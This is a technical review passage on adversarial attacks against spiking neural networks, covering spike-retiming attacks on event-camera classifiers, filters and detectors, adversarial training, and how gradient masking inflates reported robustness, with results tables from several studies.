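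The attack then builds two versions of the input. The **soft shift** spreads each spike over its destinations in proportion to the probabilities:

x̃[t,j] = Σ_s π[s,j,t−s] · x[s,j]

It has a useful derivative but contains fractional spikes. The **strict placement**, x̂, contains only whole spikes. To build it, the attack sorts the possible moves by probability and goes down the list once, accepting a move only if the destination bin is free and the budget allows it. All other spikes stay where they are.

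The network receives the strict placement in the forward pass, while the gradient travels through the soft shift in the backward pass:

x_PIL = x̂ + (x̃ − stopgrad(x̃))

The bracket equals zero, so it doesn't change the input. "Stopgrad" treats its argument as a constant when the attacker differentiates, so only the derivative of x̃ remains. This is a straight-through estimator, like the one for rate encoding.

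Suppose the attacker wants to silence the example neuron on input A and may shift each spike by one bin. All three options for each spike start with a probability of 1/3. If ties go to the shortest move, the network first sees the original input, for which the loss gradient is −0.7, −1.4, 0, 0, 0. A score rises if the gradient at its destination is above the average over that spike's options, and falls if it is below. After one signed step of size 1 with κ = 1, the probabilities are as follows:

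| | One bin earlier | Stay | One bin later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike: gradient at destination | 0 (outside the recording) | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| First spike: new probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Second spike: gradient at destination | −0.7 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Second spike: new probability | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

The first spike's top-ranked option lies outside the recording, so the placement discards that option and leaves the spike in bin one. It moves the second spike to bin three. The result is 1 0 1 0 0, and the neuron does not fire.

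A weakness of the soft shift is that the gradient can favour moves that the attack can't make. Here it favours moving the first spike past the edge of the recording, which amounts to deleting the spike, and the strict placement never allows that.

### Penalties for crowding and overspending

Several spikes may favour the same bin, although only one can have it. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate the expected number of spikes in each bin, occ, and penalise any excess over one:

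crowding = (1/N) · Σ max(occ[t,j] − 1, 0)²

N is the number of spikes before the attack. A second penalty applies when the expected total shift, or the expected number of moved spikes, exceeds the budget ε. If S is that expected amount, then

overspending = max(S/ε − 1, 0)

A limit on each spike's shift needs no such penalty, because the list of options already enforces it. The attack maximises

J = L − 20 · crowding − 10 · overspending

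and updates every score by a signed step, φ ← φ + α · sign(∂J/∂φ), with α = 1. It keeps the scores between −10 and 10 so that no probability gets stuck near 0 or 1. The attack runs for 20 iterations with a per-spike limit and 40 with the other budgets.

The overspending penalty has most of its effect at the start. With ten equally likely bins, a spike has a 90% chance of moving. On DVS-Gesture, the expected number of moves is then about 147,000, while the budget is 4,000. If the penalty determines the sign of every early update, the chance of moving drops to 55%, 14% and then 2.2% over the first three iterations. The expected number of moves is then about 3,600, which is within the budget, so the loss can determine which spikes move.

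The placement doesn't always find the best arrangement. It can't swap two spikes on the same line, which would use up two moves without changing a binary grid. It also never retries a rejected move. For example, both spikes of input A can legally shift one bin later, but only if the second spike moves first. If the first spike's move ranks higher, the placement permanently rejects it because the second spike still occupies bin two. Yu and colleagues don't claim to find the strongest retiming, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful retiming exists.

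### Success on binary and integer grids

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on N-MNIST, DVS-Gesture and CIFAR10-DVS with ten time bins. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified recordings from N-MNIST, 100 from CIFAR10-DVS and every correctly classified gesture in the DVS-Gesture test set. One of the networks, SpikingResformer, is a spiking transformer. The table shows success rates on binary grids. The smaller and larger move budgets are 200 and 400 spikes on N-MNIST, and 1,000 and 4,000 on the other two datasets.

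| Dataset | Network | Every spike may shift one bin | Smaller move budget | Larger move budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | ConvNet | 100% | 13.0% | 98.5% |
| N-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 100% | 78.9% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | VGGSNN | 98.9% | 18.3% | 99.8% |
| DVS-Gesture | ResNet-18 | 98.9% | 27.7% | 98.5% |
| DVS-Gesture | VGGSNN | 96.4% | 55.8% | 98.9% |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 43.8% | 99.2% |
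| CIFAR10-DVS | ResNet-18 | 100% | 26.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | VGGSNN | 100% | 25.0% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikingResformer | 100% | 52.0% | 100% |

Limiting each shift to one time bin still gives more than 92% success on every network, but it lets the attacker move every spike that has room to move. Results with a cap on the number of moves are more informative. On DVS-Gesture, 4,000 moves affect 2.45% of the spikes and fool all three networks at least 98.5% of the time. The paper's abstract reports over 90% success on this dataset while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. With 2,000 moves, about 1.2% of the spikes, the attack exceeds 90% only on SpikingResformer (90.9%). It succeeds 87.2% of the time on VGGSNN and 67.9% on ResNet-18.

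Attacks were usually less successful on integer grids than on binary grids. With a total shift of 8,000 bins on DVS-Gesture, the success rate was 98.4 to 99.6% on binary grids and 55.0 to 68.8% on integer grids. This was despite the attacker's advantage on integer grids, where one move can carry several events.

Yu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on binary grids rely on whether a bin contains any spike, which moving a single spike can change. They also argue that event counts spread the neurons' inputs over a wider range, so normalisation, which divides by that spread, reduces the effect of the same shift. Their derivation gives an upper limit on the effect of a shift, so it makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

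Some of the apparent resistance came from a weak attack that missed most of the harmful retimings. On integer N-MNIST, an attack that targeted VGGSNN alone fooled it only 11.2% of the time with 300 moves. In another test, Yu and colleagues optimised the attack over six networks together, and 300 moves fooled VGGSNN 97.6% of the time. Its clean accuracy was 99.71% in both tests, so it was probably the same network.

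### What each part of the attack contributes

The next table shows the attack's success rates against VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture when Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time. In the version without PIL, the network receives the soft, fractional input during the search, and the attack converts it to a strict placement only at the end.

| Grid and budget | Full attack | Without PIL | Without crowding penalty | Without overspending penalty |
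|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, one bin per spike | 96.4% | 92.7% | 95.6% | not applicable |
| Binary, total shift 8,000 | 98.5% | 84.3% | 98.5% | 76.6% |
| Binary, 4,000 moves | 98.9% | 88.6% | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Integer, three bins per spike | 85.0% | 63.0% | 77.6% | not applicable |
| Integer, total shift 16,000 | 79.1% | 61.5% | 77.2% | 42.4% |
| Integer, 8,000 moves | 95.9% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 84.9% |

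The overspending penalty matters most when the budget limits the total shift. Without it, the search can settle on long moves that use up the budget after only a few spikes. Feeding the network whole spikes during the search helps in every row by 4 to 22 points. The crowding penalty makes almost no difference on binary grids and adds about 2 to 7 points on integer grids.

### Finer time bins

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of time bins for VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture, keeping the budgets fixed as numbers of bins or moves:

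| Time bins | Binary, total shift 8,000 | Binary, 4,000 moves | Integer, total shift 16,000 | Integer, 8,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 79.1% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 48.0% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 49.2% | 23.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| 40 | 29.1% | 13.3% | 57.8% | 81.7% |

On binary grids, finer bins make the attack much less successful, partly because a budget counted in bins then covers less time. With 20 bins instead of ten, each bin is half as wide, so a total shift of 8,000 bins covers as much time as 4,000 of the original bins. The attack had 90.6% success with 20 bins, close to the 89.8% it had with ten bins and a budget of 4,000. With 40 bins, the matching budget is 2,000 of the original bins, which gave 53.3% success. The attack had only 29.1% success with 40 bins, so the shorter shifts explain only part of that drop.

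Yu and colleagues point out that finer bins separate events that used to share a bin, so the grid contains more spikes and 4,000 moves affect a smaller share of them. Shorter shifts can't explain the drop under the move budget, because each moved spike may still go anywhere on its line.

When the budget grows with the number of events, fine time bins offer little protection. Dipu and colleagues ran the official code for the retiming attack on recordings with 160 bins and let it move about 10% of the events. The attack fooled their convolutional spiking network every time, with a mean displacement of 277 milliseconds.

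One bin in that experiment lasted about 42 milliseconds, which implies recordings of roughly 6.8 seconds. If the ten bins in the original tests also cover a whole recording, each lasts about 0.7 seconds, far longer than any sensor jitter. When Null could move spikes by only one 42-millisecond bin, its success rate against the convolutional network fell to 34.7%. On N-MNIST, Dipu and colleagues used bins of 2 milliseconds and windows of 20. With these settings, moving 10% of the events fooled the convolutional spiking network only 4.1% of the time. Spiking networks may therefore be much less vulnerable to shifts that resemble real jitter.

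### Targeted attacks and transfer

Retiming succeeds much less often when it has to produce a particular wrong label. Yu and colleagues first targeted class 0 for every DVS-Gesture recording. On VGGSNN with a binary grid, the attack succeeded 26.8% of the time with a one-bin limit and 62.8% with 4,000 moves, compared with 96.4% and 98.9% when any wrong label counted. On integer grids, 8,000 moves produced class 0 in 47.2% of cases. The same budget succeeded 26.8% of the time when each recording had a random target, so class 0 seems to be an easy target.

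With 12,000 moves, success on random targets reached 30.8%, about the same as the 31.4% for the sparse dynamic attack, which levelled off at about 34% even without a budget. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that targeted attacks on event grids are inherently difficult. However, the earlier Gumbel-softmax attack on raw events reached 86.7% targeted success on DVS-Gesture, though against a different network and with large changes to the input. The 34% ceiling may therefore be due more to the sparse dynamic attack than to event grids.

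In the results so far, the attacker has the network's weights. To test an attacker without them, Yu and colleagues computed attacks on VGGSNN and applied them to other networks. With 4,000 moves on a binary grid, the transferred attacks fooled ResNet-18 81.0% of the time and SpikingResformer 55.4%. On integer grids, the rates were 43.2% and 16.4%.

### Retiming compared with adding and deleting spikes

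Yu and colleagues compared retiming with SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack, allowing retiming as many moves as the other two had flips. Because a move can change two bins rather than the one changed by a flip, the table also gives retiming's success with half as many moves.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Retiming, full budget | Retiming, half budget | SpikeFool | Sparse dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
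| N-MNIST, ConvNet | 400 | 98.5% | 13.0% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 400 | 100% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 400 | 99.8% | 18.3% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet-18 | 4,000 | 98.5% | 67.9% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 4,000 | 98.9% | 87.2% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18 | 4,000 | 80.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% | 100% |

At the full budget, retiming beats the sparse dynamic attack in five of the six rows and loses clearly on CIFAR10-DVS. With half as many moves, it wins only for VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture. That lead is uncertain because Yu and colleagues report 100% for the sparse dynamic attack in their filter tests, rather than 85.0%, at the same budget and apparently on the same network.

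Retiming achieves high success rates even though it can't move spikes to other lines. This shows how strongly these networks depend on timing, but it doesn't make retiming the more efficient attack.

### Do these attacks exploit spiking dynamics?

Yu and colleagues conclude that retiming exploits the temporal dynamics of spiking networks and affects conventional networks less. They tested this on N-MNIST by optimising attacks jointly over three spiking networks and three conventional convolutional networks of matching design. The table shows success rates on binary grids for an attack limited to a total shift of 500 bins, and for one limited to three bins per spike, a total shift of 750 bins and 300 moves together.

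| Design | Spiking, total shift 500 | Conventional, total shift 500 | Spiking, three limits | Conventional, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 50.9% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 28.2% | 96.5% | 93.0% | 71.6% |
| VGG | 32.3% | 97.1% | 91.9% | 75.6% |

With a total shift of 500, the conventional networks fail far more often, which contradicts the conclusion. With three limits, the spiking networks fail more often for two of the three designs.

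Both comparisons partly measure how well the search worked, since a perfect search would never do worse under looser limits. Any retiming that meets the three limits also has a total shift of at most 750, yet the attack fooled the spiking ResNet-18 93.0% of the time under all three limits and only 70.6% of the time under that total-shift limit alone. Similarly, on integer grids, success against the conventional ResNet-18 fell from 73.1% to 54.7% as the total-shift budget rose from 500 to 1,000.

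Dipu and colleagues make a broader comparison, using Null with 10% of the events. Their spiking networks are a plain convolutional network and a residual network, and their conventional networks are a transformer and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a memory from one time step to the next.

| Dataset | Spiking convolutional | Spiking residual | Transformer | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
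| N-MNIST | 4.1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 61.2% |
| DVS-Gesture | 81.6% | 34.1% | 51.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 93.4% | 65.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| N-Caltech101 | 44.5% | 36.2% | 70.7% | 89.5% |

On every dataset, the GRU is the most vulnerable network and the spiking residual network is the least vulnerable. A timing attack therefore does not require a spiking network, as the attack on a conventional ResNet-34 had already shown. Networks that process events in fine time steps can be vulnerable regardless of the type of neuron they use.

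These figures don't show that spiking networks are safer, either. The attacker has true gradients for the GRU and the transformer but only surrogate gradients for the spiking networks, which may explain some of the gap.

### Filters and monitors

Event camera systems often filter out noise before classification. Yu and colleagues tested three such filters with VGGSNN on binary DVS-Gesture recordings. A refractory filter drops an event if the same pixel has fired recently, and two smoothing filters average each value with its neighbours, one in time and the other in space. A probability p sets the strength of each filter. The attacks made 4,000 spike moves or bin changes.

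| Filter | p | Clean accuracy | Retiming success | Sparse dynamic attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Refractory | 0.2 | 49.0% | 87.2% | 60.2% |
| Temporal smoothing | 0.1 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 35.5% |
| Temporal smoothing | 1 | 56.3% | 68.5% | 30.2% |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.4 | 32.6% | 59.5% | 39.3% |
| Spatial smoothing | 1 | 22.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Only full spatial smoothing nearly stops the retiming attack, but the network then classifies fewer than a quarter of the clean recordings correctly. Light temporal smoothing removes most of the sparse dynamic attack's success but hardly affects retiming. This may be because an added spike often stands alone, so averaging weakens it, whereas a retimed spike belongs to a line that was already active.

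The smoothing results don't quite fit the description that each recording is smoothed with probability p. At p = 0.1, about nine recordings in ten would be unchanged, and the sparse dynamic attack should still succeed on roughly 90% of those. The reported success rate is 35.5%, so the filter probably altered more than a tenth of the input. Training the network on filtered recordings might reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

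A monitor could look for the retiming instead of trying to undo it. Null keeps the event count in each eight-bin window the same at every pixel and polarity, so a monitor that receives only those counts can't detect it. When Dipu and colleagues shifted the window boundaries by one bin, the counts in the original and altered recordings differed by 8.1% on average, but a real monitor has only the altered recording and can't make this comparison. Dipu and colleagues also fitted a detector to clean recordings, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but the attacks by Yu and colleagues still succeeded undetected 98.6% of the time.

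Cruder retiming is easier to detect. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in a network by retiming some of its training recordings, for instance by squeezing all events into one time bin. The network learns to associate this pattern with the attacker's chosen class. Defences that add up events over time miss the pattern because the count at each pixel stays the same, but a detector that checks the number of events per time step can find it. A gradient-based attack that moves 2% of the spikes changes the counts per time step far less.

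### Training on retimed spikes

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked recordings while it learns. Yu and colleagues applied it to VGGSNN, using retimed DVS-Gesture recordings. To save time, they searched with the soft shift alone and made a strict placement only at the end. The earlier comparison showed that this shortcut makes the attack weaker.

On integer grids, attacks had the lowest average success rate against the network trained with a total-shift budget of 8,000. The table compares that network's accuracy with the undefended network's, calculated from its clean accuracy and the attack success rates.

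| Attack | Undefended | Trained on retimed spikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| One bin per spike | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Three bins per spike | 14.2% | 43.4% |
| Total shift 2,000 | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Total shift 8,000 | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 moves | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| 4,000 moves | 30.9% | 55.6% |

Training helps against large attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 26 points. Against small attacks, the trained network does worse than the undefended one because it already makes so many mistakes on clean inputs. Across the nine budgets that Yu and colleagues tested, training raises average accuracy under attack from about 46% to 55%.

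Even this gain may be overestimated. The trained network is more accurate when each spike may move three bins than when it may move only one, even though every attack allowed at one bin is also allowed at three. The search at three bins must have missed some successful attacks, so the true accuracy there is at most 40.6%.

Training on other kinds of attack helped less. Networks trained on ordinary PGD attacks or on flipped spikes kept 64 to 78% clean accuracy but averaged only about 43 to 49% under retiming. Most of their apparent improvement in attack success rate disappears after accounting for their lower clean accuracy.

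Networks using binary grids did much worse. Training on retimed spikes reduced clean accuracy from 95.1% to between 22.6% and 48.3%, depending on the training budget. The most accurate of these networks classified only 6.3% of recordings correctly under a total shift of 8,000. Yu and colleagues also tried TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean inputs against consistent predictions under attack. One version reached 53.5% clean accuracy, but only 13.9% when each spike could shift by one bin.

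Lee and Myung's conventional network had lost much less clean accuracy. Training on shifted events lowered it only from 85.0% to 80.7%, while raising accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 52.8%. But their attack took only three steps, so a longer one might have reduced the gain.

Regularisation could remove the need to compute retimed recordings during training. In *On the Role of Temporal Granularity*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measure a spiking network's sensitivity at each time step and add a penalty that limits it. Such a penalty might also help against retiming, since the score for moving a spike depends on the gradients at its old and new time steps.

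## Judging whether a failed attack shows a robust network

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack followed a useless gradient. In the second case, which researchers call gradient masking, some input within the perturbation budget would fool the network, but the gradient doesn't lead to it.

Given a directly encoded pixel of 0.70, the example neuron reaches a peak potential of 0.949 over five steps. A rectangular surrogate of width 0.08 passes a gradient only for potentials between 0.96 and 1.04, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the pixel. PGD started from the original image also leaves it unchanged, however many iterations it runs. Raising the pixel to 0.80, which a budget of 0.1 allows, would make the neuron fire, but an evaluator would record that the neuron withstood both attacks.

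Gradient masking had already misled researchers working on conventional networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They identify three causes of masking, all of which can occur in spiking networks. The firing step has no usable derivative, so the gradient is missing or incorrect. Poisson encoding is random, which makes a single gradient unreliable. Backpropagation through time creates a long chain of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

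Athalye and colleagues attack networks with non-differentiable operations by approximating those operations in the backward pass, as a surrogate gradient does. A spiking network's firing step is one such operation, so every gradient attack through it depends on an approximation, even if the network wasn't designed as a defence.

### Early claims of inherent robustness

Sharmin and colleagues argued in 2020 that spiking networks are inherently robust. Most of their evidence came from transferred attacks. They computed perturbations on a separately trained conventional network and applied them to three networks with the same layout: a conventional one, a spiking one converted from it, and a spiking one trained further with spikes. The table shows accuracy under seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

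| Layout and dataset | Conventional | Converted | Trained with spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The advantage of training with spikes ranges from 0.9 to 6.7 points. As noted earlier, white-box attacks gave mixed results.

Sharmin and colleagues attribute the spiking network's robustness mainly to its discrete input and its neurons' nonlinear response, including their leak. Reducing the number of time steps from 150 to 50, which makes the Poisson input coarser, raised accuracy under attack by about five points. Increasing the leak raised it by three to six points. But both experiments again used attacks computed on a conventional network. Fewer steps and a stronger leak also make a spiking network behave less like a conventional one, so the attacks may have transferred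 less well. This would also explain why the converted network, which computes nearly the same function as a conventional network, showed no advantage.

Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, express the effect of the leak as a formula. If an attack changes a neuron's input by J at every step, its potential after t steps changes by

J · (1 − τᵗ) / (1 − τ)

ignoring resets. In the example neuron, this never exceeds 2J, whereas without a leak it would reach 5J after five steps. However, the leak shrinks the contribution of the clean image by the same factor, so it doesn't make the attack any smaller relative to the image.

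Discrete activity can absorb a small change completely, as when the example pixel rises from 0.70 to 0.71 and the neuron stays silent. Sharmin and colleagues found that a layer of LIF neurons reduced the size of the perturbation in one attacked image from 0.6 to 0.3. But an attacker who optimises against the spiking network can look for changes that cross a threshold. Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding, a defence that also makes the input discrete, and reduced its accuracy to 0% when it was used without adversarial training.

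Sharmin and colleagues' FGSM transfers suggested that spiking gradients are weak, and their PGD transfers show the same pattern. PGD attacks on a conventional network left 4.7% accuracy when computed on another conventional network and 13.8% when computed on a spiking one. Against a spiking network, attacks computed on a conventional network left 9.7% accuracy, and those computed on a spiking network left 17.0%.

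Liang and colleagues' direct attacks on spiking networks succeeded almost every time, but attacks designed for conventional networks fooled the spiking ones less than 12% of the time. They interpret the low transfer rate as robustness and attribute it to binary activity, which resembles the rounding in low-precision networks, and to the leak and threshold, which filter out weak noise. The low rate shows that the two kinds of network fail on different inputs, but it doesn't show that spiking networks are robust.

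The low rate may also be due to how they made the attacks. Their attack on the conventional network stops as soon as it succeeds, so the altered image lies just past that network's class boundary. Sharmin and colleagues instead used the full budget of 8/255, and when they transferred their FGSM attack from a conventional network to a spiking one, it fooled the spiking network about 76% of the time.

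Liang and colleagues also found that fooling a spiking network required a larger change to the image than fooling a conventional one. This comparison depends on how well each attack searches for a small change. With 15 time steps, their spiking attack changes pixels by at least 17 brightness levels unless the attacker scales the changes down, while the attack on the conventional network had no such minimum.

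### The re-evaluation of adversarially trained networks

Wang and colleagues tested how far stronger attacks would lower the reported robustness. They trained networks on images attacked with five steps of PGD at 8/255. They left out undefended networks because Auto-PGD with many iterations and a basic surrogate often has a 100% success rate against them. The main CIFAR-10 network was a 19-layer spiking ResNet with direct encoding and four time steps, which they then attacked with the same 8/255 budget but 100 iterations.

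They also changed how the attack takes its steps. PGD moves every pixel by the full step size, even if the pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. Their method, SA-PGD, keeps a running record m of each pixel's gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0.5 · m⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + g / ‖g‖₁

v⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0.8 · v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + g² / ‖g²‖₁

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + clip(η · m⁽ᵏ⁾/√v⁽ᵏ⁾, −η, η) )

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g over all pixels, Π is the usual projection back into the budget, and η is a step size that the attack adjusts by the same rule as Auto-PGD. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

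Suppose two pixels have gradients of equal size, but one gradient keeps its sign while the other alternates. Both pixels have the same v. For the steady pixel, m grows to twice the size of one normalised gradient, while for the alternating pixel it settles at two thirds the size of one normalised gradient. The alternating pixel therefore moves only a third as far at each step, before clipping.

The clipping ensures that no pixel moves by more than η in a single step. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule without clipping, and that attack beat Auto-PGD at low iteration counts but fell behind at higher ones. SA-PGD had the highest success rate at every iteration count they tried.

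The attack using the training surrogate and Auto-PGD succeeded on 75.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The attack using SA-PGD and ASSG, the surrogate that adapts its sharpness to each neuron, succeeded on 88.4%. The network's clean accuracy was 78.7%, so its accuracy was about 19% under the first attack and about 9% under the second. The next table gives the accuracy under attack for five gradients, calculated from the success rates.

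| Gradient | Accuracy left by Auto-PGD | Accuracy left by SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RGA | 28.4% | 27.5% |
| PDSG | 24.1% | 24.6% |
| From training | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| HART | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| ASSG | 12.5% | 9.1% |

An evaluator who used only RGA would have reported about three times the accuracy that remained under the strongest attack. RGA and PDSG both produced weaker attacks than the training surrogate, although both had beaten it in their designers' shorter tests.

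Better steps strengthened the attack only when the gradient was good. SA-PGD left the network's accuracy slightly higher than Auto-PGD did when both used the training surrogate, but 3.4 points lower when both used ASSG.

Choosing the best setting of A for each ASSG result doesn't overstate the network's weakness, because a real attacker could also try the nine values that Wang and colleagues searched. They also found that the attack's success varied little with A.

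The remaining 9% is probably still an overestimate of the network's robustness. Increasing another ASSG setting, which widens the surrogate for neurons whose potentials vary a lot, raised attack success from 88.4% to 89.3%. Success was also still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations.

The gap was even larger for a network whose neurons have no reset and mix all time steps together. Its accuracy was 16.6% under Auto-PGD with the training surrogate but 1.1% under ASSG with SA-PGD, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

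### What remained of each defence

Wang and colleagues also tested three methods that add to or modify adversarial training. Regularised adversarial training (RAT) constrains the weights to limit how much any layer can amplify a change. Sparsity regularisation (SR) penalises large input gradients. The third is TRADES, which Yu and colleagues also tried against retiming. In this table, the weaker attack is Auto-PGD with the training surrogate, and the stronger is SA-PGD with ASSG.

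| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, weaker attack | CIFAR-10, stronger attack | CIFAR-100, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 19.4% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| With RAT | 80.0% | 23.4% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| With SR | 77.9% | 30.5% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 27.3% | 16.6% | 6.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack cut RAT's advantage over plain adversarial training from four points to less than two. SR kept nearly nine of its eleven points, and TRADES kept almost all of its eight. SR and TRADES therefore seem to provide some real protection, but even the best network classified fewer than one in five images correctly.

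The CIFAR10-DVS networks kept 41% to 48% accuracy under the stronger attack. But a budget of 8/255 allows only fractional changes to the event grid, so those figures are weak evidence of how the networks would perform against an attacker who adds, deletes or moves whole events.

Weak attacks can also undermine adversarial training. Wang and colleagues point out that most adversarial training of spiking networks uses five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate. This rewards a network for lowering its loss on the attacked images, whether it does so by resisting small changes or by making the surrogate gradient point in directions that don't help the attack.

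### Does a sparse gradient protect the network or hide its weakness?

SR comes from Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*. They noticed that spiking networks tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes of the same size, and asked how large the gap can be. Let g be the gradient of the correct class's probability. For a small budget ε, random noise changes that probability by a mean square of ε²‖g‖₂²/3, where ‖g‖₂² is the sum of the squared gradients. The worst possible change has a square of ε²‖g‖₁². The ratio is

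3 · ‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂²

which lies between 3 and three times the number of nonzero gradients. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have equal gradients, the adversarial change is 9,216 times as damaging as noise by this measure. If only one gradient is nonzero, the factor is 3.

The proof treats the surrogate gradient as the network's true gradient, so its limit on the damage applies to a smoothed model of the network. Liu and colleagues describe the ideal result as an image trapped in a local minimum, where gradient-based attackers can't make progress. The network could be robust around that image, but there could also be a damaging input slightly further away that no gradient leads to.

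Their training penalty has the same ambiguity. It takes a small step of 0.01 in the direction of the gradient's signs and penalises the change in the network's output. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network less sensitive or by making the surrogate gradient point in a harmless direction.

Liu and colleagues tested for masking more thoroughly than most. They attacked each image with three differently shaped surrogates and with RGA, and counted the image as broken if any attack worked. They also tried 30 widths of the training surrogate's triangular shape. These are the accuracies of VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD:

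| Attack | RAT | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate only | 16.2% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| Several surrogates | 11.5% | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| 30 widths | 11.9% | 16.2% | 27.1% |

The SR network lost 6.6 points when the attacker could choose the width. Ten steps of Auto-PGD with several surrogates lowered its accuracy further, to 21.9%, while 50 steps of ordinary PGD left it at 27.7%. Liu and colleagues did not combine the 30 widths with Auto-PGD, which would probably have lowered it again. Still, on a larger network without adversarial training, SR also raised accuracy from 67.5% to 86.3% under random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. That test uses no gradient, so masking can't explain the gain.

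RAT did much worse in these tests than in its original evaluation, where its VGG-11 network had 21.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Liu and colleagues' copy had 3.3% accuracy under ten steps of Auto-PGD with several surrogates, compared with 10.4% for a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

Later work makes stronger claims about sparse gradients but tests them with weaker attacks. Luu and Luu (2025), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that some undefended spiking networks match or beat defended ones. Their 50-layer network correctly classified 73.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.6% under seven steps of PGD at 8/255. They attribute this result to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region and sends the gradient back only to that value.

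To test the explanation, Luu and Luu switched to average pooling, which spreads the gradient over all of each pooling region. In an 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.8%. They interpret this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the same numbers would appear if average pooling only gave the attacker a better gradient.

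Luu and Luu's evidence against masking, that the overall size of the gradient stays stable, doesn't rule it out, because a gradient of normal size can still point the wrong way or miss the pixels that matter. They also use phase coding, which spreads the binary digits of a pixel's brightness over successive time steps, but don't explain how the attack passes a gradient through it. They don't report results for another surrogate, a longer attack or a gradient-free attack, and they acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their comparison. Since longer attacks often reach a 100% success rate against undefended spiking networks, 40.6% is probably a large overestimate.

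Two newer defences keep membrane potentials away from the threshold. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reduces the share of potentials in the range where the surrogate passes a gradient, and reports better accuracy under both gradient-based attacks and random noise. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports 40% fewer neurons near the threshold and a sparser gradient.

Both could provide real protection, since a neuron far from its threshold is harder to switch on or off, but they also remove the gradient that the attack uses. If a potential moves from 0.95 to 0.70, the attack must raise it by 0.30 instead of 0.05 to reach the threshold of 1, and a rectangular surrogate of width 0.5 centred on the threshold no longer passes any gradient. A perturbation that raises the potential by 0.35 could still make the neuron fire, and an attack with a wider surrogate might find it. To distinguish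 real protection from a missing gradient, an evaluator should choose the attack's surrogate after training, to suit the new potentials.

### Networks trained with local rules

Some local learning rules use random matrices in place of the true weights, and these matrices provide a clear case of masking. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, locally trained networks looked more robust than networks trained by ordinary backpropagation when the attacker also used the random matrices.

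To find the cause, the researchers started with an ordinary FGSM attack and replaced the true weights in its backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. The attack got weaker until they had replaced four layers. They then copied a locally trained network's weights into a network with the same layout and computed the gradient through the true weights. This attack did much more damage. A white-box attacker already has the true weights, so they have no reason to use the random matrices.

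The study used only FGSM and three steps of PGD, with a step size of 0.07, which is larger than the entire perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 (at most 16/255, or 0.063). Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. The study's attacks were therefore strong enough to expose the false robustness, but too weak to support its other findings, that recurrent spiking networks mostly resist attacks better than feedforward ones and that spiking networks resist them better than conventional ones.

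### A checking procedure

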